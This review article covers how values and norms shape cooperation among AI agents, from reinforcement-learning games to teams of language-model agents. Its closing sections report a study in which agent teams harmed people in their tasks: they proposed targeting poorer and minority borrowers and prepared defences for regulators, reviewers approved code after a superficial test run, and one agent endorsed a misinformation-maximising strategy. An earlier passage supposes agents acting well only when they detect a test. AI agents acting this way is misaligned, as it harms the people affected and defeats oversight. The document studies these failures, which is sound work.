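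The agents receive their apples at different times, so each agent compares running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade, rather than the rewards from a single step. The strongest results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05. Here b can be far below the threshold of 1/3 because a lead now counts at every step until it fades. If the totals kept 90% of their size from one step to the next, the penalties for a lead of one apple over everyone else would start at 0.05 and add up to about 0.5.

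| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents feel guilt | large improvement | small improvement |
| Agents feel envy | no improvement | large improvement, even with one envious agent |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned. In Harvest, agents have to leave apples unpicked, and guilt is a less reliable signal of when to do so. An envious agent fines whoever takes too much, and the others learn to take less. But each fine destroys points worth 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call this route to cooperation grossly inefficient.

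The penalty for inequality helps in large part because it comes almost at once, while the harm from greed appears long after the greedy act and so is hard to learn from. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

Envy can also be purely destructive. In a separate two-player game, envious agents learned to press a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples, although they gained nothing from it. Guilt worked only when guilty agents made up a large share of the group, and Hughes and colleagues call these agents "quite exploitable".

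### Groups with different degrees of concern

In those experiments, the designer chose the penalties by hand, usually the same for the whole group. McKee, Gemp and colleagues asked whether a group does better when its members differ, in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a 2023 paper on the same measure, also describes a competitive orientation, in which a person tries to maximise the gap between their own outcome and other people's.

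McKee and colleagues express the division as an angle. It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

reward = own payoff − w × |target angle − actual angle|

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both produce an angle of 45°, so the angle, like the equality measure, can't distinguish them. An agent that aims for 45° prefers cooperation only because it also counts its own points. An agent that aims for 0° loses reward whenever others receive anything, which is not quite ordinary selfishness.

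The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time, on Cleanup and a variant of Harvest called HarvestPatch. For each game, they trained 12 populations whose members all had the same target and 80 with a spread of targets. Some of the averages were:

| Population | Total reward, HarvestPatch | Equality, HarvestPatch | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
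| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

An equality of 1 means that all agents received the same positive reward, and 0 means that one agent received everything. The populations of pure altruists earned a high total reward, but a few agents collected most of it. When every agent aims for the others to get the apples, some agents still have to eat them, and most agents learned to help the few that did. Researchers often measure success by total reward, which doesn't show this division of labour.

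McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations do better when equality is taken into account. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in the mixed populations and 15.8 in the uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the strong results at that angle may come from the level of concern rather than the mixture. At 45°, where the two can be compared directly, the mixed populations earned slightly more in both games but were slightly less equal. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets seemed to help a little in HarvestPatch when average concern was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup. The evidence that a high level of concern helps is much stronger than the evidence that diversity does.

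### Rewards based on moral theories

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) replaced the agents' own payoffs with rewards based on moral philosophy. Pairs of agents learned over 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. In the original game, each agent receives 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and the other receives 1.

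| Agent | Reward in each round | With its own kind | With a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff | both defect | both defect |
| Utilitarian | sum of both payoffs | both cooperate | selfish agent exploits it |
| Duty-based | −5 for defecting against an agent that cooperated in the previous round | both cooperate | selfish agent exploits it |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating | both cooperate | selfish agent exploits it |
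| Equality-seeking | higher when payoffs are more equal | both defect in half of the runs | both defect |
| Kind and equality-seeking | average of the two | both cooperate | selfish agent exploits it |

The exploitation happened in every run. The utilitarian agent's reward is twice the equal mix of payoffs, so it cooperates for the reason given earlier. The kind agent's reward doesn't depend on payoffs, so losing points gives it no reason to stop cooperating.

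The duty-based agent's rule permits it to defect against a defector, but cooperating and defecting then both give it a reward of 0, so it has no incentive to protect itself. Only the equality-seeking agent defended itself against the selfish one. It also exploited the cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs, although longer training slowly removed this behaviour.

The damage a selfish agent does also depends on the game. In Tennant and colleagues' experiments with the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, selfish agents exploited cooperative ones in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, selfish and cooperative agents reached mutual cooperation more than 55% of the time.

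### Protecting a cooperative agent

An agent that counts its own points as well as its duty has a reason to defend itself. Suppose α counts its points but subtracts a penalty of 4 for defecting against a β that cooperated in the previous round. After β cooperates, the penalty outweighs the 3 points that α gains by defecting, so α cooperates. After β defects, no penalty applies, so α defects. α therefore plays tit-for-tat, and any penalty above 3 has the same effect when β's behaviour doesn't depend on α's. If α cooperates in the first of ten rounds, a β that always defects can exploit it only in that round.

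Defection is harder to define in games with many steps. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained agents that begin by cooperating, respond when a partner exploits them, and then try to return to cooperation. They showed that such agents can maintain cooperation in dilemmas modelled as Markov games. Because the agents' own strategy protects them, they don't need every partner to have good values.

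### Populations that choose their partners

Agents can also protect themselves by avoiding bad partners, if their values lead them to. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 agents in which each agent could see everyone's last action and choose whom to play. The nine types of agent were the four moral types from the earlier study, the selfish type, and four antisocial types, such as one that tries to reduce the total payoff. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types, and learned for 30,000 episodes.

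Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70% cooperation. Those with a duty-based majority reached only 60%, although the duty-based agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. These agents had learned to choose partners that defect. Their rule forbids defecting on a partner that has just cooperated. Every agent in the experiment made some random moves, so a duty-based agent could break this rule by accident, and it was least likely to do so with a partner that habitually defected.

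The defectors also learned to choose the duty-based agents. As a result, the duty-based agents earned the fewest points of any type, though they often scored very well by their own moral measure. They followed their rule faithfully, but in a way that left the population worse off.

Selfish agents unexpectedly cooperated about 40% of the time when most of the population were equality-seekers, whereas they mostly defected in the other populations. Tennant and colleagues link this to the equality-seekers' own cooperation rate, which was also about 40%. The population as a whole cooperated less than those with other prosocial majorities, and its equality came from mutual defection as much as from mutual cooperation. A designer might choose a majority of equality-seekers to influence a few selfish newcomers, but everyone else would cooperate less than under another prosocial majority.

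Agents may not always need to care about one another to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) models populations of purely selfish, short-sighted learners that adjust their strategies in repeated games. Differences in learning speed can keep such a population from settling into constant defection, and randomness in learning can have a similar effect. This weakens the case for changing what agents value if the only aim is cooperation. But the effect depends on having a population of learners, and it gives no agent a reason to help when helping doesn't benefit that agent.

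### Improving the worst-off agent's position

Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by its worst-off member can guide individual agents as well as how value systems are combined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that follows it receives the lower of the two payoffs as its reward. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6, mutual defection is worth 3, and an outcome where only one agent defects is worth 0. The rule therefore favours mutual cooperation over mutual defection, whereas a measure of equality alone rates them the same.

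| α's reward | Both cooperate | α exploits β | β exploits α | Both defect | Chance that β cooperates above which α does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, k = ½ | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | α always cooperates |
| Guilt, b = ½ | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Guilt and envy, b = ½, a = 1 | 6 | 4.5 | −9 | 3 | 8/9 |
| Lower of the two payoffs | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1/3 |

An agent rewarded according to the worst-off player's outcome is more willing to cooperate with a partner that might defect than an agent whose reward includes a penalty for guilt or envy. It defects if it knows its partner will defect, because cooperating would leave one of them with nothing. An agent that weighs its own and its partner's outcomes equally would still cooperate in that case.

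Norms that emerge from agents' behaviour can be exploitative if each agent considers only itself. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) gave learning agents a module that applies a Rawlsian fairness principle to the effects of their behaviour on others. In two simulated harvesting scenarios, societies of agents with the module had higher welfare, fairness and robustness than societies without it. The norms that agents with the module learned also helped the least advantaged.

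The principle doesn't always help an agent choose in a larger group. If γ has nothing and α can't help it, the lowest payoff stays at 0 whatever α does, so the principle gives α no reason to prefer one action to another, even if β could gain a lot. One way to avoid this is to combine principles. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) summarises her work with Ajmeri on agents that do this. In a berry-harvesting simulation, these agents produced fairer and more sustainable societies than agents with a single principle. Woodgate adds that different ways of combining the principles may suit different situations, and that both lines of work used simplified scenarios.

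### Moral rewards for a language model

The agents described so far started with no knowledge and learned one game. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, so it might learn something more general from a moral reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma2-2b-it, a small model with about two billion parameters.

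The model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat or another learning model. In each prompt, it received the payoffs and the last moves and had to choose between two actions. The researchers labeled these "action1" and "action2" and left out the game's name so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. They compared four rewards: the game's own points, a utilitarian reward, a duty-based reward, and a combination of points and duty. They also penalized any answer other than the two permitted actions.

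The models learned the moral strategies, and a model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this through further training on a moral reward. This happened even though the prompt asked which action would score the most points. However, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner also earns the most points over a long game, so cooperation with this partner alone doesn't show that a model has adopted a moral standard. The researchers therefore had reason to include other partners in their main experiments, including one that always defects.

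Certain moral strategies also carried over to several other matrix games, which, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, are defined by a table of payoffs. This suggests that the model had learned more than a response to one table. But it is far from showing that a model trained on such tables would treat its partners well in an ordinary negotiation, where nobody labels the actions or lists the payoffs.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It compares language models in social dilemmas described in moral terms, such as protecting privacy or producing goods cleanly. All the models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, and their behaviour also varied with the moral description and with whether their survival was at risk. Part of the difference between the games may come from scoring, because players in the public goods game could get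 partial credit for contributing some of their resources.

A designer can also train a model on worked answers instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one moral. The researchers calculated what each type of agent would choose in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, and fine-tuned each version on its type's choices.

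Their moral agent draws on an economic theory called *homo moralis*. In its basic form, the agent gives weight m to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, and weight 1 − m to its actual payoff. In the running example, defecting gains 3(1 − m) on the actual payoff and loses 3m on the moral part, so the agent cooperates when m is above ½, even though it gives no weight to β's payoff.

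### People outside the group

Agents that care about one another can harm everyone else, as when the two companies cooperate by keeping prices high. Suppose each company's customers lose 7 points when it keeps its prices high. If both companies do so, they gain 6 points in total compared with low prices, and their customers lose 14.

Two selfish companies that meet once will undercut each other, which is good for customers. If both have k above 1/3, they will keep prices high without an agreement, a threat or any belief about what the other will do. Concern was so effective in the original game because it needed none of these, and this collusion is unusually stable for the same reason.

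The result changes if α gives its customers the same weight as it gives β. A high price then changes α's reward by −3(1 − k) + 6k − 7k = −3 + 2k, which is negative for every k up to 1. α keeps its prices low however much it cares about others, because the customers lose more from a high price than β gains. The worst-off principle is less reliable here. It favours low prices if high ones would leave the customers poorer than the companies, but it would not protect customers who started out much richer.

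The games that Hughes, McKee and Tennant used could not have revealed this problem, because only the players receive rewards. Even the utilitarian agents in the population of 16 added up only their own payoff and their current partner's.

In Schwartz's terms, agents that care only about one another have benevolence without universalism. A larger k isn't enough to make them care about outsiders, because the designer also has to decide who counts and find out what happens to them. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the running total of every player's rewards. Customers aren't players, so their losses would affect the companies' rewards only if someone measured and included them.

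## Choosing rules that lead a group to its values

Making an agent care about others requires access to the agent, which the operator of an online marketplace often lacks because other companies build the agents that trade there. The operator can still change the rules under which the agents interact, and suitable rules may lead even selfish agents to an outcome that the group values.

### Pooling payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

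Suppose a norm puts a share t of every payoff into a common pool and splits the pool equally between α and β:

α's income = (1 − t) × own payoff + t × (sum of both payoffs) ÷ 2

Cooperating lowers α's payoff by 3 and raises β's by 6, so it raises the sum by 3. This changes α's income by −3(1 − t) + 1.5t, or 4.5t − 3, whatever β does. The change is positive when t is above 2/3, so cooperating is then the best choice even for an agent that cares only about its own income.

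| Joint action | α's income, t = 0 | t = 2/3 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The pool affects α's choice exactly as concern for β with k = t/2 would, but α's values stay the same. It also protects a cooperative agent. With t at 0.8, an α that always cooperates with a β that always defects ends ten rounds with 36 points instead of the zero it would have without the pool. β ends with 54, less than the 60 it would get by cooperating.

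A fine of 4 points for every defection would also remove the dilemma. However, someone would have to see who defected, whereas a pool needs only a record of payoffs. Either norm would also help two companies keep their prices high.

### Letting a program search for the rules

Algebra is enough for one parameter and two agents. For larger societies, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) uses simulation. The designer describes the possible states of the society, writes norms with adjustable parameters, and defines a function that scores how well a state fits a value. A program then simulates the society under many parameter settings and looks for the one with the highest average score.

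The pool's only parameter is t. If the simulated agents are selfish, the score for personal gain is −1/3 at every t below 2/3 and 1/3 at every t above it. Because the score is flat on either side of 2/3, a search method that follows a slope would get no help from it. Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which doesn't need a slope. It keeps a population of candidate settings, combines the better ones into new candidates, and repeats.

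The quality of the rules the search finds depends on how well the scoring function represents the group's values. If the designer scores only equality, the program will accept t = 0 and constant defection as a solution.

### A society with taxes and evaders

Montes and Sierra test the method on 200 agents that start with random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the model sorts them by wealth into five groups of 40. Each agent owes a tax that depends on its group, but ten agents always try to evade it. Any evader the authorities catch pays the tax plus a fine. The taxes and fines go into a fund, which grows by 5% and is then divided among the groups in fixed shares.

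Four norms govern this process. Their twelve parameters are five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%), and the size of the fine. The values are equality, measured by the Gini index, and fairness, which here means that evaders end up poor. Fairness scores 1 if all the evaders are in the poorest group and −1 if none are. Only the state after ten steps counts, whereas the earlier alignment formula averages over all the steps.

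The program tests each of 100 candidates in 500 simulated runs before it produces the next generation. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, add two searches that aim for both values. One maximises the product of the two scores, and the other maximises the lower of the two averages.

| | Equality | Fairness | Product of both | Lower of the two |
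|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

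The search stops once a candidate scores above 0.9, so the settings in the first two columns are very good but may not be the best, although Montes and Sierra call them optimal.

The norms for equality tax all groups at similar rates and return the money almost evenly. According to Montes and Sierra, the norms for fairness instead take wealth from the top groups, where uncaught evaders gather, and send it to the middle groups, where most agents are honest.

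An evader in either of the two richest groups loses all its wealth if caught, because the tax and fine together exceed what it has. It then falls into the poorest group, which receives 2% of the fund while the middle group receives 42%, so it has almost no way to recover. An evader has only about a 1 in 400 chance of avoiding being caught for ten steps.

Honest agents are trapped too. The poorest group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so the group always includes at least 30 honest agents. The fairness score does not account for them.

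The fairness score can also mislead in the other direction. Montes and Sierra conclude from the −0.28 score of the equality norms that pursuing equality is bad for fairness. But a society without norms scores −0.59, so the equality norms raise the share of evaders in the poorest group from about 20% to 36%. In the society that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders still end up among the richest agents. The score doesn't reflect this because an evader at the top counts the same as one in the middle.

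### How much each norm contributes

A designer may want to know which of the four norms produces the result, but this is hard to determine when norms depend on one another. Suppose α and β hide their payoffs from the pool unless an inspector is certain to find them. Neither pooling nor inspection has any effect alone, but together they raise the score for personal gain from −1/3 to 1/3.

Montes and Sierra divide the credit using the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory. The program adds the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the improvement from adding each one. In the example, the norm added second always brings the whole improvement of 2/3, so each gets 1/3. To remove a norm from the tax model, the program replaces its parameters with neutral ones: no taxes, equal shares of the fund, no catching of evaders, or no fine.

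| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness | Credit for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column should add up to the improvement over a society without norms. The first two do, but the third adds up to 0.83 instead of the stated 0.88, so at least one figure is wrong.

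The 0.03 for redistribution in the first column measures only the small difference between equal shares and the shares the search found, because the neutral setting already divides the fund equally. Montes and Sierra take it as a sign that collecting taxes makes the society more equal and paying them back hardly matters, which can't be right for nearly flat taxes. If two agents have 20 and 80 and each pays a quarter, they have 15 and 60 left, and the Gini index is still 0.3. It falls to 0.225 only when they split the 25 they paid equally.

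Taxes can be useful even though tax rates have a value of 0.00 in the last column. Adding taxes when nobody catches evaders can make the outcome worse, which can cancel the good that taxes do in combination with the other norms.

### Selecting norms from a list

Sometimes a designer already has a list of possible norms and only needs to choose among them. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, start from how each value judges an action. Performing the action gets a score from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy), and so does skipping it. The two scores can't both be positive or both be negative. An obligation then promotes the value by

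(score for performing − score for skipping) ÷ 2

A prohibition has the same number as the obligation, but with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the designer chooses the fraction.

The weights come from a ranking of the values. The lowest value has weight 1, and each higher value has a weight of 1 plus the sum of the weights below it, which gives 1, 2, 4 and so on. The example is the public civility game, in which agents come across litter on their way to a destination. Serramia and colleagues rank civility above timeliness, and the last column shows the results with the ranking reversed.

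| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score, civility first | Score, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up litter in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Agents must clean up all litter they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Agents may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard optimisation program selects the set of norms with the highest total. It can't select two norms together if they conflict or if one makes the other redundant. These two relations come from an earlier version of the method, in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018). Every pair of norms in the litter example has one of these relations, so the program selects only the duty to clean up litter in one's way.

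Montes and Sierra object that earlier work of this kind assumed how far each norm supports each value. The 2023 method partly addresses this objection by deriving the support from judgements about actions. But it still doesn't check what happens when agents follow the norm, and a fixed score for one agent's action can't represent a value such as equality, which depends on the joint action. Adding up separate scores also ignores the effect of norms that work only in combination. If pooling and inspection each score 0 because neither achieves anything alone, selecting both doesn't raise the program's total score.

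The method also takes the society's value system as given. Serramia and colleagues apply it to data from the European Values Study. The values are religion and permissiveness, and the candidate norms concern divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. Suppose a country ranks religion first, and an action is as bad by the standard of religion as it is good by the standard of permissiveness. A prohibition then scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the program selects it. The calculation gives no extra weight to the people the prohibition would restrict.

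### Norms for groups that want different things

In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani adapt the tax model to a society with conflicting aims. The government wants equality. The richest group wants as much of the total wealth as possible, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, the middle group wants fairness, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest group has no value of its own.

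An evolutionary search looks for settings that are Pareto optimal across the values, and the agents then vote on which one to adopt. Riad and colleagues ran four search algorithms 30 times each. NSGA-II did best on average with two values, and MOEA/DD did best with five. MOMBI2 did very badly with two values, but with five it found the best single result on one of the two quality measures. A designer therefore can't assume that an algorithm tested on a few values will suit many.

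With equality and fairness as the only values, the vote selected norms that scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness. Riad and colleagues consider this better than the results of Montes and Sierra, but the comparison isn't fair because the selected norms set the chance of catching an evader at 92%, above the model's limit of 50%, and the shares of the fund added up to 276%. In the five-value solution, the second-richest group gained 105% of the fund, which suggests that the simulation paid out more money than it had.

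The five-value solution still scored 0.76 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, but it taxed the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate, although a low rate was the only thing that group valued. The voting procedure may explain this. Each agent chooses at random which norm matters most to it, then votes for the setting with the highest number for that norm. If this rule is taken literally, an agent that cares most about its tax rate votes for the highest rate.

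### When agents evade the rules

In the tax model, evaders evade at every step and honest agents always pay, whatever the norms are. Agents that compared the costs might behave differently. If the authorities catch an evader with probability p and the fine is f times the evaded tax, an evader pays on average p(1 + f) times as much as an honest agent.

Under the norms for equality, this is 0.44 × 1.61, or about 0.71. Even with the highest chance and fine the model allows, it is only 1. If the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax, as the 2021 paper suggests, agents that look one step ahead and care only about money never have a reason to be honest. The norms for fairness might still deter an agent that looks further ahead, because a caught evader can get stuck in the poorest group.

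Evasion can also destroy cooperation. Suppose α and β both hide their payoffs from the pool, with the same chance of being caught and the same fine as under the norms for equality. A pool with t = 0.8 then works like one with t = 0.57, which is below the 2/3 needed for cooperation, so both agents defect. The operator would have to raise t above 0.94 to restore cooperation.

One response is to make evasion impossible. Montes and Sierra note that virtual environments often allow perfectly enforced norms. A marketplace can automatically deduct the pool's share from every payment it handles, but not from payments the agents make elsewhere. Where evasion remains possible, a designer can raise the fine f or the chance p of catching evaders until p(1 + f) is above 1.

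Ajmeri and colleagues add that some disobedience may be desirable, because a pattern of violations can show that a norm conflicts with the members' values, though a single violation may not. They suggest letting agents test a norm by breaking it when the risk is low and doing so serves a value, and asking the agents to justify these violations.

### When real agents differ from simulated ones

A search finds good norms for the agents in the simulation. Suppose a designer assumes that α and β care a little about each other (k = 0.2). Cooperation is then their best choice whenever t is above 4/9, so the designer might choose t = 0.5. If the real agents are selfish, they will defect.

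The tax model leaves out an even more important response, which is that high taxes can discourage people from working. Its agents earn nothing, and the only new wealth comes from the 5% growth of the fund, so a tax rate of 72% at every step makes the society as a whole richer. Montes and Sierra say the model isn't a reliable picture of real tax policy. They left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and the same search could use agents that decide whether to obey. Such agents would answer the objection only if their decisions resembled real ones, which the tax experiments don't test.

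In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) criticise the opposite omission in research on moral agents, which often ignores that an agent guided by values acts alongside other such agents in an environment governed by norms.

### When the population changes

Norms that suit one population may fail when agents join or leave. Suppose cooperating still costs an agent 3 points and gives one other agent 6, but n agents share the pool. The share needed for cooperation is then 3 ÷ (3 + 3/n):

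| Agents in the pool | Cooperation pays if t is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 200 | 99.5% |

A pool of 70% therefore sustains cooperation between α and β but fails once γ joins. In the tax model, the fairness measure itself can fail. If the society had 50 evaders, only 40 could fit into the poorest group, so fairness could never score above 0.6. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on which kinds of agents a society contains and in what proportions.

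They also acknowledge that norms designed in advance can't successfully regulate a system whose members come and go. The alternative is to revise the norms while the system runs. For example, a program can monitor the agents and change a norm whenever it detects a conflict. Riad and colleagues plan a version of their method that works while the system is running.

Ajmeri and colleagues treat this kind of revision as part of a longer process. In their model, each actor is a person or organisation together with the software agent that acts for it. They call a balance between the actors' values and the norms "value-norm equilibrium", and a lack of balance "disequilibrium". In disequilibrium, an actor may have to choose between breaking a norm and acting against its own values. This can happen because the actors' values differ, because the norms neglect some of those values, or because actors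 discover their priorities only when they have to act on them.

The organisation can respond by revising its norms, and the actors by reconsidering their values. Ajmeri and colleagues see risks in relying on either response alone. An organisation that always adapts to its members may follow passing demands, while actors that never reconsider may force it to adopt ever more rigid or complex norms. Norms can also change too slowly to stay relevant or too quickly for the actors to coordinate.

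The model also has two tipping points. The first comes when changes in values force a change in norms, as when members lose confidence that an organisation can protect their security. The second comes when a norm has become so widely accepted that it changes what people value. Nobody yet knows how to predict either point. The paper is a research agenda with six open challenges and reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence that this approach can steer a society back to equilibrium.

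Measuring the balance is one of the six challenges. Counting violations isn't enough, because with a pool of 80%, selfish agents and agents that value the group's total both cooperate in every round. The operator could tell them apart by switching off the pool for a round, when only the agents that value the group's total would keep cooperating. But selfish agents that recognised the test might also cooperate in that round to get the pool back.

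## What teams of language-model agents do

The agents in the tax model and the gathering game acted on values written as formulas. An agent that runs on a large language model has no such formula to inspect. Its values come from the text it learned from, its developer's later training, and the prompt that gives it a role and a task. In a team, its behaviour also depends on messages from other agents. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* therefore treats alignment in such teams as partly an organisational problem, in which the agents have to develop shared norms and ways to coordinate.

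### What a language model prefers

A language model's choices between pairs of values may not form a consistent ranking. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) compared models' choices between Schwartz's values and found cycles in nearly all the models. A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent, but these cycles occur within a single model. No set of weights can reproduce a cycle in which a model chooses equality over gain, gain over security, and security over equality, because the first two choices imply that equality outweighs security. The paper attributes the cycles to models responding to cues in the particular situation instead of reasoning about the values in the abstract.

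*CoopValue* (Tang and Yeh, 2026) puts the choices into cooperative situations. Its 1,778 scenarios cover conflicts between all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values, with about 40 scenarios per pair on average. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses only 12 pairs, all from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. *CoopValue* also includes neighbouring values such as benevolence and universalism, which conflict when, for example, helping a friend means neglecting strangers.

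The scenarios involve three kinds of cooperation: reciprocal, coopetitive (a mixture of cooperation and competition) and altruistic. For example, a colleague who asks for help might return the favour later, be competing for the same promotion, or have nothing to offer. Tang and Yeh tested 24 models from eight families to see how their preferences vary with the kind of cooperation. They conclude that designers should assess a model in interactive settings before choosing it for a cooperative task. A model that puts benevolence above achievement when it expects a favour in return may not do so with a rival.

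A model's actions may also differ from the choices it makes when asked. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that the values researchers elicit from models correlate only weakly with the models' preferences between actions, whichever elicitation method they use. The results also changed with details such as the format of the answer options. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) places agents in working software environments where two values conflict, on the grounds that behaviour reveals values better than statements do.

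### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether aligned agents make an aligned team. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to teams of agents running on the same model.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy with managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another. A communication director wrote the final proposal. Each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them.

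A software team handled the other two tasks. A project manager divided the work into tickets, and coding agents wrote the programs and approved one another's work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, although the false articles in the data tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

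The software scores came from running the programs. For the consultancy, seven language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics questions came from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so a low score means that a proposal departs from the developer's own standard. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for two versions of Claude:

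| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the older model, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. One of the largest gaps was in a task called Loan Profit. In this task, a bank reported that it earned most from poorer and minority customers who extended their loans and paid late fees, and asked how to raise profits by 25%. The single agent refused to target these customers and proposed a programme to improve their finances. The team proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, offering loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the practice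 to regulators. In a blog post about the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

### How an objection gets lost

The agents in these teams shared a goal, so a Prisoner's Dilemma can't explain the result. Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and attribute the result to how the teams divided and coordinated the work.

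An agent with a narrow task, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, usually did it without considering the proposal as a whole. Agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and later stopped writing to them. An agent that refused to take part therefore dropped out of the discussion while the work continued. Other agents went along with a harmful suggestion but added caveats to it. In the loan task, some of these caveats made the plan easier to defend without making it less harmful.

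The software team had a formal review, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague approved the strategy even though it had written a more balanced algorithm.

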